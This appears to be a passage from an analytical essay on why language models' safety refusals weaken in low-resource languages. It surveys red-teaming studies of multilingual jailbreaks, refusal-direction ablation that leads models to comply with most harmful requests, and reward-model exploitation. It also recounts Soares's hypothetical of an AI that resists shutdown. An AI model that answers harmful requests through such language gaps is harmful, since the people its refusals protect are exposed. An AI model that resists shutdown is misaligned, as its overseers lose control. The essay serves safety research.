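The first view requires ability to fall more slowly than safety as text becomes scarce. Shen and colleagues' following rate, a rough measure of ability, suggests that this did not happen in Llama 2. In Meta's chat version, the following rate rose from 33.0% to 90.8% in high-resource languages, but only from 24.8% to 36.8% in low-resource ones. The improvement in following was therefore only 21% as large in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, while the reduction in harmfulness was 56% as large.

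Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests that received a relevant, harmful answer. For Meta's chat version, this is about 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones. By this measure, the model was more dangerous in languages with more training text. In Hausa or Urdu it usually did not understand the request, though it refused less often when it did.

The researchers also measured both rates for GPT-4, a much more capable model. In nine high-resource languages, its harmful rate averaged about 1% and its following rate nearly 100%, compared with 30% and 74% in nine low-resource languages. (The 35% that Lucas and colleagues report for languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese matches the average of those three, which were among the worst.) From the high- to the low-resource languages, the share of refusals among relevant answers fell by about 29 points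 and the following rate by about 25. GPT-4 gave relevant, harmful answers to about 22% of the low-resource requests, up from under 1% in high-resource languages. That increase is worrying, but 22% is still below the 25% that identical curves could produce.

None of this refutes the first view. The following rate covers only harmful requests, and a bad translation can lower it as easily as a lack of ability can. The harmful rate for Meta's version in low-resource languages is based on only the 37% of replies that were relevant, and these probably came from the requests it understood best. The two rates may also have different minimum values. But the experiment is not evidence that ability outlasts safety, because its measure of ability fell about as much as safety in GPT-4 and more than safety in Llama 2.

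### What later models show

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* measured comprehension as well as safety, and its results look more like the predicted band. The 2026 study tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole based largely on English. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 12 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English, but 23 points less often in Yoruba, and the researchers attribute the apparent safety in Yoruba to poor comprehension. Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern, with a rise of 15 points in Pidgin and a fall of 12 in Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers, however, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. This is consistent with a language lying below the band for one model and inside it for another. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in both languages than in English, so the band is not inevitable.

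Aziz and colleagues also found that models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, which is hard to explain as a general breakdown. The gap is widespread. Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026) tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages, counting only requests that a model had handled safely in English. The average share of unsafe answers in the other languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% depending on the model, though poor translation may explain some of the variation between languages.

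Other results are harder to reconcile with the first view. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations of models by five developers. Each configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. OpenAI's models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the view predicts. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explains little of this, since it appeared in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

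Safety training can also work about equally well across languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter compared four models with copies that lacked the internal direction that produces refusals. Each copy keeps most of the original's abilities, so the difference in harmful answers shows roughly how much safety training contributes in a language. The contribution was fairly even across six languages in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but uneven in Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. In Llama 3.3 it was slightly larger in Thai than in English, and they note that Thai is the only one of the five non-English languages that Meta officially supports. Chinese has far more text on the web than Thai, so the developer's effort seems to matter as well as the amount of text.

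A small test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a gap, but a modest one. None of the 75 English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in five other languages. Rates in those languages ranged only from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The researcher thinks two more years of multilingual safety training had closed much but not all of the gap seen in GPT-4, although errors by the translator or the automatic judge could account for some of the unsafe answers.

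### How far languages can test Soares's claim

Even a clear band would support only part of Soares's argument. It would show that behavior learned from a narrow set of safety examples extends less far than abilities learned from trillions of tokens. But the sharp left turn is a prediction about systems that become much more capable. A model that switches from English to Khmer becomes less capable, so it gains no new options that might strain its earlier good behavior.

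The causes would differ too. Soares expects competence to undermine good behavior because some of that behavior gets in the way of a system's goals. Soares gives the example of a fictional company that trains an AI to let its operators remove it from video games. The AI later resists shutdown because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. A model might answer a harmful request in Hausa simply because it failed to connect the request with its English training, without having any goal that refusing would frustrate.

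Soares would probably not put much weight on language data. In a footnote, Soares calls models' success on moral questions "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment, and expects systems to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. By that reasoning, neither reliable refusal in every language nor a failure to refuse in Hausa would be strong evidence about the claim. Soares concedes that it is inconvenient to hold a view that offers so little further evidence in advance.

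Comparing successive generations of models would be a somewhat closer test, because ability does increase from one generation to the next. If ability generalizes further than safety, each new generation should become competent in a language with little text before it refuses reliably in that language, and the band should move toward languages with less text. Yoruba lay below the band for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English on a translated exam, so on the first view, the lower edge of the band for a model like that would lie among languages with less text than Yoruba.

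## Second view: safety training spreads through concepts shared across languages

In online discussion of Leike's question about InstructGPT, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope suggested that training on human preferences mostly changes the parts of a model that handle abstract concepts, and that every language uses these same parts. Other parts, specific to each language, translate words into these concepts and back, and keep working as before. A model that has learned in English to follow instructions, or to refuse dangerous ones, would then do so in any language it can translate. The model also needs this translation to answer questions, so its ability and safety should weaken together as text in a language becomes scarce.

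The person who had raised the question in that discussion thought there was little to explain. "Follow instructions" seemed the only natural generalization of "follow instructions in English", just as someone who has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Some training is ambiguous. For example, if a coin always lies at the end of a video game level, an AI trained on the game may learn either to get the coin or to reach the end. Training an AI to follow instructions in English did not seem ambiguous in this way.

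Models may well represent refusal with a concept shared across languages. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse requests that contain certain English words. Both rules would do well on English training data, but only the first would also work in Hausa.

Others in the discussion replied that expecting a result is different from explaining it. People in 10,000 BC expected lightning to start fires without knowing how. Pope had only assumed that the concept circuits were independent of language, and one commenter asked whether anyone had established that preference training changes those circuits. Researchers have since gathered evidence on both points.

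### Judging may be easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Millidge treats alignment as the ability to judge whether an outcome is good and capability as the ability to bring it about, and expects judgment to extend further into new situations. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one. Many more people can criticize outcomes than can improve them, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often small additions to a language model, sometimes a single layer, which suggests the language model already contains most of what judging requires. A judge can also do fairly well by treating doubtful cases as bad, while a system that acts has to get the details right. People also write so much about their values that a model learns about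 them in pretraining with almost no extra training.

Millidge doesn't discuss languages, but the argument fits them well. To refuse a request in Khmer, a model has to read it well enough to notice the danger and then write a stock sentence. To help, it also has to write correct and detailed Khmer. Some amount of text could therefore be enough for refusing but too little for helping. This is the last column of the table in the previous section, where refusal needs a tenth as much text as ability and the model never helps with more than 6% of harmful requests. (A model that understands Khmer but replies in English, as InstructGPT often did in other languages, would escape this limit.)

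Soares's supporters would reply that a model can judge well and still act badly. Millidge partly concedes this, admits to not fully understanding how training instills values in the part of a system that chooses actions, and warns that a system trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in one model, training on documents OpenAI classed as aligned led to about the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training on misaligned ones. Both kinds of training did have an effect on tests closer to the documents. The experiment varied the situation, not the language, but it shows that training a model on documents about good behavior may not change how it acts.

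### Shared concepts inside models

Pope's assumption that languages share concepts now has good support. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If sharing keeps growing with size, the second view predicts that safety gaps between languages will narrow in larger models, even without more training text.

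*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) studied how Llama 2 translates words. If the model represents a concept separately from the language, it should still be able to use an average of its representations of that concept across several languages. The study concluded that the model does represent concepts separately from language, and found that it determines the output language before the concept.

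Concepts are only partly shared across languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that directions taken from English steered a model's sentences in other languages more effectively than directions taken from those languages themselves, which is encouraging for the idea that English training reaches other languages. But the directions for different languages, though similar, each had a language-specific part, and some models relied on English more than others.

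All these models were trained on ordinary mixtures dominated by a few languages, so they can't show how much text a language needs before it joins the shared concepts. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text and the other four splitting the rest evenly. They also trained a model without English. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (active equally often in all five). In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output with every mixture, including the one without English.

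So a shared space forms even when each of the other languages has only 2.5% of the text, 1/36 as much as English. Text on the web is split far less evenly among languages, and this experiment doesn't show that a language with as little text as Swahili would join the shared space.

Harrasse and colleagues also examined why models that share concepts still do worse outside English. Their tokenizer gave all five languages equal weight, but it often cut Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first few layers to reassemble them. Features near the output also responded more weakly in the languages where the model failed. Both problems occur when the model translates into and out of the shared concepts, which is where Pope's account would predict them.

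### A refusal direction found in English

A model may use the same concepts of size and opposites across languages without using the same mechanism to refuse requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found such a direction in several open models and tested whether it also controlled refusal in thirteen other languages, using 572 harmful requests translated into each.

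When the researchers disabled the English direction, the models refused much less often in every language. Disabling directions found in German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, and the models then complied with roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in most languages. Strengthening the English direction increased refusal. Gemma 2, a model from Google, stopped complying almost entirely in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. These results are about the best evidence for Pope's proposal, because they show that refusal training done mostly in English produced something that affects refusal in all these languages.

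But a shared direction helps only if a harmful request activates it. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three models complied with before any intervention. It averages the results within each tier from the first section, which groups languages by their share of the web.

| Model | English | Nine other high-resource languages | Arabic, Korean and Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
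| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 56.6 |

Compliance rises as text becomes scarcer, slightly at first and then very steeply. But Yoruba is the only low-resource language here, and its compliance rates are probably too high. Another study, described in the previous section, found that Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English because it understood so little Yoruba. Wang and colleagues' automatic judge sorted replies into refusals and compliance, so it may have counted many confused replies as compliance.

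Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in languages other than English because they separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly in those languages. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 to 0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. That explains why English is safest, but not how the other languages rank in safety. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

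Before computing each language's direction, the researchers dropped the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer, which would have removed a large share of them in Yoruba. The finding that the directions are parallel therefore shows only that when the model refuses in Yoruba, it does so in much the same way as in English. Tests of harmfulness directions in low-resource languages could show whether the model fails to detect the harm in the other requests or detects it and answers anyway.

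### English training that spread

The most direct test of Pope's proposal is to train a model in English alone and see what changes in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, did this with toxic text such as insults and threats. Their models are outdated now, but few studies since have traced the spread so carefully. They took models without safety training and trained them on 24,576 pairs of English continuations to prefer the non-toxic one in each pair. Then they had the models continue about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages, 25 times per opening. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one continuation was toxic, averaged over the languages.

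| Model | Before training (%) | After English-only training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters. The training made the models' text somewhat less fluent, but BLOOM's exam scores in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed, so the model had not simply become incapable.

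Li and colleagues then looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using English text, they identified 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, that promoted toxic words. These neurons were active before toxic text in many languages, and the words they promoted came from several languages. Turning them down reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had also made these neurons less active in every language. So for this behavior, preference training changed circuits that languages share, as Pope had supposed.

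Li and colleagues found a measure that predicted how well the training worked in each language. They took 200 toxic English sentences and their translations, and checked how often the model's internal representation of a translation was closest to that of its English original. The more often this happened in a language, the more the English training reduced toxicity there. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. These languages also differ from English in other ways, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the amount of text.

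Refusal may not spread across languages as readily as reduced toxicity. Shen and colleagues found that English safety examples helped Llama 2 mostly in English, whereas Li and colleagues started from the same model and cut toxic text by more than half across 17 languages. Different training methods may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ, since a model can avoid toxic text by making certain words less likely, but to refuse, it must recognize what someone is asking for and change its response.

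#### Reward models and instruction following

Reward models also work across languages, which supports Millidge's claim that judgment transfers well. In another early experiment, *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in one language and used them to improve a model's summaries in another language. They tried all pairs of six languages and ran a similar test on chatbot conversations in three. In the best cases, people preferred the improved answers more than 70% of the time. Some models did better with a reward model from another language than with one from their own language. The researchers suspect that a reward model learns to favor particular words in its own language, and that a model writing in another language cannot exploit this.

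In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 86,000 preferences, either in English or in machine translations into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They then tested how often the models picked the better of two answers in the four non-English languages. On the safety questions, the English-trained models were right about 83% to 89% of the time, beating the models trained in the language being tested by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. Poor translations may have weakened the models trained on them. But Shen and colleagues' reward model did no better than guessing in low-resource languages. Judgment seems to transfer well to Korean and Chinese, at least with newer models, but that isn't evidence that it transfers to Hausa or Igbo.

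Instruction following spreads most easily. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, trained Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 examples of instructions and answers. Training in any one of 12 languages made the model better at following instructions in the others. The researchers then replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in 11 other languages, about four in each, and the model improved considerably in those languages. In another version of the experiment, a similarly small number of examples in five languages also improved it in six languages absent from the training examples. The model probably learned from these examples to apply its training beyond English, as we would expect from Pope's account, since so few could hardly have taught it Estonian or Hebrew. Later work extended preference training to more languages,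 and Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, also found benefits from cross-lingual transfer in a model covering 23 languages.

Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between transfer and the amount of pretraining text, and Wu and colleagues could not predict transfer from that amount. Both studies looked at the language of the training examples or ratings. They show that a language with less text can still be a good one to train in, but they provide little evidence about how much such a language benefits from training in English.

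### What the view predicts

In the simplest version of Pope's account, a model either translates a request into the shared concepts or fails to. If it succeeds, it treats the request just as it would in English. If it fails, it neither helps nor refuses. When u is the share of requests it translates successfully, then

ability in the language = u × ability in English

refusal in the language = u × refusal in English

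harmful help in the language = u × harmful help in English

Ability and refusal fall in exact proportion, and the model is never more dangerous in another language than in English. Suppose it refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and helps with the other 2%. In a language where it understands half of all requests, it would refuse 49% of the harmful ones and help with 1%. This is a much stronger prediction than the previous section's 25% limit for identical curves, which treated understanding and refusal as independent.

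GPT-4 in 2023 did not fit this version. It gave relevant, harmful answers far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so it must have understood many requests that it would have refused in English.

A more realistic version allows for degrees of activation. A request in Hausa might activate the shared concepts faintly, enough for the model to identify the topic but not the harm. Safety would still depend on how closely the language is tied to the shared concepts, but refusal might need a closer tie than answering does. The first view also assumes this, so the two views can agree about the mechanism and disagree only about how strong the signal has to be. Supporters of the second view would have to show that refusal needs no stronger signal than a competent answer, which the training experiments above do not test.

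The views also differ about what should predict safety. On the second view, the amount of text matters only because it ties a language to the shared concepts. A model should be equally safe in two languages with equally close ties, even if one has ten times as much text. The language with less text might have such close ties because it benefits from a closely related language. A measure like Li and colleagues' sentence matching should therefore predict refusal better than token counts do, and adding token counts to that measure should not improve the prediction.

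### Languages the tests left out

Most of the supporting evidence comes from languages the models already handled well. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, because their toxicity detector did not cover any. Wu and colleagues used only languages with relatively plentiful text, and warn that the results might differ for languages with less. Shaham and colleagues included Swahili, but all 12 of their main languages were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues say their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little text.

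This is a serious gap, because the two views lead to similar predictions for languages with abundant data. In the first section's invented example, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of a language reaches 91% of its English refusal rate in that language. It would look as if English safety training had spread very well, even though the example assumes the first view is true. The difference between the views would show only in languages with less data.

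Studies suggest that models connect low-resource languages only weakly to English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compared the neurons that matter most for safety in different languages. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons, but low-resource languages shared fewer with English and with one another. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* likewise found only weak connections between low-resource languages and English safety representations. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that most studies attribute the poor transfer of safety to uneven representations from pretraining.

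The second view would predict weak ties for languages with unreliable refusals, but such ties support it only if ability is equally poor in those languages. The neuron comparison does not show whether it is. Overlap may also be a poor measure of the ties. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) argues that languages can share safety circuits without any transfer between them, because transfer also requires the model to use those circuits when it processes a harmful request in the other language, and the training to change them in a way that improves safety in that language.

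*Who Transfers Safety?* describes safety in languages with less data as dormant, and aims to activate it by training a model on 802 English requests with safe answers and their translations. Even if this makes the model safer, it would not settle whether safety training spreads through shared concepts, because the translated examples both link the language to English and directly teach the model to refuse in it. A cleaner experiment would strengthen that link using only harmless translated sentences, then check whether refusals improved as much as answers to ordinary questions.

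Claude Fable 5.2 offers another test, because its exam score in Yoruba is close to its score in English. If the Yoruba score fairly measures how well Yoruba connects to the model's concepts, the second view predicts that the model refuses harmful requests almost as reliably in Yoruba as in English, while the first view allows a large gap.

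## Third view: languages differ in too much besides the amount of text

The first two views treat the amount of text as a cause. In the first, scarce text weakens refusal before ability, and in the second, it weakens both by weakening the language's connection to shared concepts. But Yoruba also differs from English in its grammar, tone marks, speakers' internet access and the attention it gets from AI developers. If any of these differences affects refusal, models could refuse more often in languages with more text even if the amount of text had no effect.

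Nobody seems to defend this view in full, and the case for it comes mostly from limitations that researchers acknowledge in their own results. Aziz and colleagues tested refusal in 23 languages. They caution that their check on translation quality does not show whether data scarcity causes the refusal gap, and that six low-resource languages are too few to draw conclusions about types of language.

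### A common cause

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A plausible graph for languages starts with the speakers' wealth and internet use. People with money and good internet access write more web pages, so there is more text for pretraining. They are also more valuable customers, which gives developers a reason to collect safety examples in their language. Translation programs work better in their language too, because companies invest in it and have more text to train on. The tokenizer also handles their language better, because developers choose its vocabulary from samples of text, which contain more of that language.

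These links are inferred, and their strengths are unknown. The number of speakers seems to matter less than one might expect. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on why models do worse in some languages, reports that the amount of web text in a language corresponds poorly to population.

A common cause can produce what looks like a dose-response curve. Suppose a developer adds one safety example in a language for every million tokens of pretraining text, and refusal depends only on those examples. Refusal would then rise steadily with the amount of pretraining text, but adding text without adding examples would not change it. A steady rise therefore makes an accidental difference between languages an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a common cause.

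Not every factor that varies with the amount of text is a confounder. If scarce text leads to a poor tokenizer, and the poor tokenizer weakens the model, then the tokenizer is part of the effect of scarcity. A researcher who wants to measure the full effect should hold safety examples constant but let the tokenizer vary. Unlike the tokenizer, a language's script does not result from how much text is available, because most writing systems are far older than the web, but it may well affect what a model learns from the text.

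### Script and kinship

Languages with the same script can share tokens, especially for names and borrowed words, so some of what a model learns about a token in one language carries over to another. Khmer shares almost no tokens with English. If English safety training partly teaches a model to react to particular tokens, that part will not help in Khmer.

Longpre and colleagues also used their comparison of one-language and two-language models to measure how sharing a script or language family affects pretraining. They scored each pair of languages, with zero meaning that the two models need the same amount of text in the target language to reach the same loss. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that did not. By the study's definition, the two-language model needed about 12% more text in the target language when the pair shared a script and 20% more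 when it did not. These percentages are rough because the researchers normalized the scores they plotted. Pairs from the same language family also scored higher, whether or not they shared a script.

The evidence for both effects is weaker than their statistical significance suggests. The researchers estimated scores for 1,444 pairs after measuring only 80 directly. Each language also appears in dozens of pairs, so one unusual language can shift many scores. Earlier studies that Shani and colleagues review give better evidence that script itself matters. In those studies, models did better in some languages with little training data after researchers rewrote the text in a script the model handled well, which changed the script but not the language.

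Researchers can use the Semitic languages to separate the effects of kinship and script. Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese are all related to Arabic. Hebrew uses a different alphabet from Arabic, though both write mainly consonants. Amharic uses characters that each stand for a consonant and a vowel together, and Maltese uses the Latin alphabet. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) trained seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 such questions in each of the three related languages, and in Japanese, Korean and French for comparison.

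Kinship did not appear to help: after the researchers allowed for the models' starting scores, the Semitic languages had gained 8.2 points less than the others. The unadjusted gains were larger in the Semitic languages, averaging 10.9 percentage points against 6.5 in the others, but the models had more room to improve there, having started at 59.9% compared with 82.7%. Hebrew's consonant alphabet, which is like that of Arabic, gave it no clear advantage either.

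Nearly all the improvement came from two models that had been bad at the test's format. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gained 33 points in French, while five of the seven models gained less than 3 points on average. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the Arabic questions mainly taught the models how to take the test.

The two studies need not conflict. Longpre and colleagues studied pretraining, in which a model learns the languages themselves, while the Arabic questions were used to briefly train models that had already learned them. Safety training also comes late, so it too might spread between languages largely regardless of whether they are related or share a script. But picking one of four numbered answers is a much simpler behavior than refusing harmful requests, and the effect of a consonant alphabet could be tested only with Hebrew.

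### How tokenizers cut words

Most tokenizers have a fixed number of entries, which developers fill with sequences that are common in a sample of text. Frequent English words get a token each, while words in many other languages are split into several. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a closely related measure, the number of tokens a text needs compared with its English version, for 120 short passages of help for beginning programmers.

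| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, but GPT-4o's tokenizer needs more tokens for it than for any of the other languages. Roy and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer poorly covers Yoruba's tone marks and the dots under some letters. A study that controls for script therefore has not controlled for fertility. The exact Yoruba figures are provisional, since the researchers used machine translation for Yoruba, Arabic and Tamil and had speakers review only the Bengali and Hindi.

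These ratios also make token counts a misleading measure of how much training text each language has. If two languages have the same token count, the one whose words are split into more tokens has less content. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a billion tokens of Yoruba contain about as much content as 420 million tokens of English. With Qwen2.5's, a billion tokens of Tamil contain about as much as 150 million tokens of English.

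Splitting words into many tokens may also weaken a model directly. The model has to combine a word's tokens before it can use the meaning, as Harrasse and colleagues observed for Arabic. Often only a word or two makes a request dangerous. If the model misreads those words but understands the rest, it may answer a request it would have refused in English. In that case, high fertility would weaken refusal more than ability. High fertility could also make the model misread the whole request, which would weaken both.

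Scarce text is only part of the reason for high fertility. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compares tokenizers each trained on a single language under similar conditions, so no language had to compete with English for vocabulary entries. Some languages still needed more tokens than others for the same content. Fertility therefore depends partly on how much text a language has and partly on the language itself, which makes it hard to decide whether to control for it.

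### Word structure and word order

Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, build words by stringing together units that each have one meaning. For example, "arabaları" consists of "araba" (car), "lar" (plural) and "ı" (which marks the object of a verb). In fusional languages, such as Spanish, one ending often carries several meanings. A single Turkish root can have millions of forms, so most of them appear rarely or never in a model's training data. A model that recognizes the usual word for a weapon may still fail to recognize an unusual form of it.

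Word order could also matter by affecting transfer between languages. Shani and colleagues report that basic word order does not reliably predict how well a model learns a language, but that similar word order does predict how well abilities transfer between two languages. Refusal in a scarce language depends heavily on transfer from English, so a model might lose more of its refusal than of its ability in a language that puts its verbs last, as Japanese does. The studies in the survey measured ability, not refusal.

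### Text measured in the wrong units

The strongest reply to the third view is that some of these differences disappear once researchers measure the dose properly. Developers often report the size of their training data in bytes, the basic units of computer storage. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, most English letters take one byte, Arabic letters take two and Khmer characters take three. Languages also need different numbers of characters to express the same content. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, combined the two in a measure they call the byte premium:

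byte premium = (bytes per character, relative to English) × (characters needed, relative to English)

If a language uses three bytes per character and needs 1.3 times as many characters as English, its premium is 3.9, about the value for Khmer. Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but a text needs far fewer of them. The researchers calculated premiums for 1,155 languages by comparing translations of the same texts.

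| Language | Byte premium | English equivalent of 1,000 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.10 | 196 |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 230 |
| Khmer | 3.91 | 256 |
| Sinhala | 2.45 | 409 |
| Amharic | 1.72 | 581 |
| Swahili | 1.07 | 935 |

A Swahili collection can thus hold almost five times as much content as a Burmese collection of the same size in bytes. Someone who compared models' performance in the two languages might attribute a gap to the Burmese script or grammar when the cause was a shortage of Burmese text.

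Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, argue that researchers have made this mistake about word structure. They first confirmed the gap by comparing 1,989 small single-language models, which covered 252 languages and were trained on matched numbers of tokens. The models of agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Tokenizers that split words in the wrong places could not explain this gap, because their splits matched the boundary between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66% of the time) than in fusional ones (53%).

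Arnett and Bergen then examined another set of models, whose developers had increased the training data in proportion to each language's byte premium. Perplexity averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that word structure does not make any language harder for a model to learn. If they are right, word structure introduces an error into the natural experiment's measure of training data, which researchers can correct, but is not a rival cause of differences between languages.

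In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) reply that the comparison is also confounded. The second set of models differed from the first in its languages, tokenizers and training texts as well as in the adjustment for bytes, and any of these differences could have narrowed the gap. They propose training two models in each language with the same tokenizer and design, one with the adjustment and one without.

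They also object to comparing perplexity across languages at all. In an invented example, a Spanish question about playing chess has a perplexity of 20, and two equally good English translations have perplexities of 22 and 18. Whether the Spanish model counts as better depends on which translation the researcher chose.

Poelman and colleagues suspect that agglutinative languages really are harder to predict. In a collection of European Parliament debates, a token inside an English word averaged 2.1 possible successors, while one inside a Finnish word averaged 7.1. They have not shown that having more possible successors causes the higher perplexity.

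Neither side has settled whether word structure matters. Correcting for bytes is sensible anyway, but it may not improve predictions much. Arnett and colleagues found that corrected data shares predicted the test scores of ten multilingual models better than the original shares did, but the difference was not significant. Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages often shrink after corrections for tokenization, encoding and the amount of text. But their survey relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's result. It is also about ability, which leaves open whether gaps in refusal would shrink too.

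### Related languages are not separate cases

Eight of the ten high-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested are Indo-European: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Russian. They descend from one ancestor, and their speakers have exchanged words for centuries. If a model refuses reliably in Spanish, it will probably do so in Italian, partly because the two languages are alike. Counting both results as independent evidence that plentiful text makes a model safe therefore exaggerates the support for that claim. This lack of independence is called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it about comparisons between societies.

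A standard formula shows how much evidence can disappear. If n cases have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry as much information about their average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the eight Indo-European languages would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

By contrast, only one of the six low-resource languages, Sinhala, is Indo-European. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet, as do seven of the high-resource languages, but Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala each have a script that no other language in the sample uses. So comparing the two groups also means comparing different language families and scripts.

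Aziz and colleagues published refusal rates that can be used to check these differences one at a time. The next table regroups the rates by language family, script and word order. Each entry is the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over three models, with the number of languages in parentheses.

| Languages | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 89.7 (8) | 77.7 (3) | 49.8 (1) |
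| Other families | 80.5 (2) | 79.8 (4) | 42.7 (5) |
| Latin script | 89.8 (7) | none | 46.4 (2) |
| Other scripts | 83.4 (3) | 78.9 (7) | 42.6 (4) |
| Verb usually last | 75.8 (1) | 74.4 (3) | 40.1 (3) |
| Other word orders | 89.2 (9) | 82.3 (4) | 47.6 (3) |

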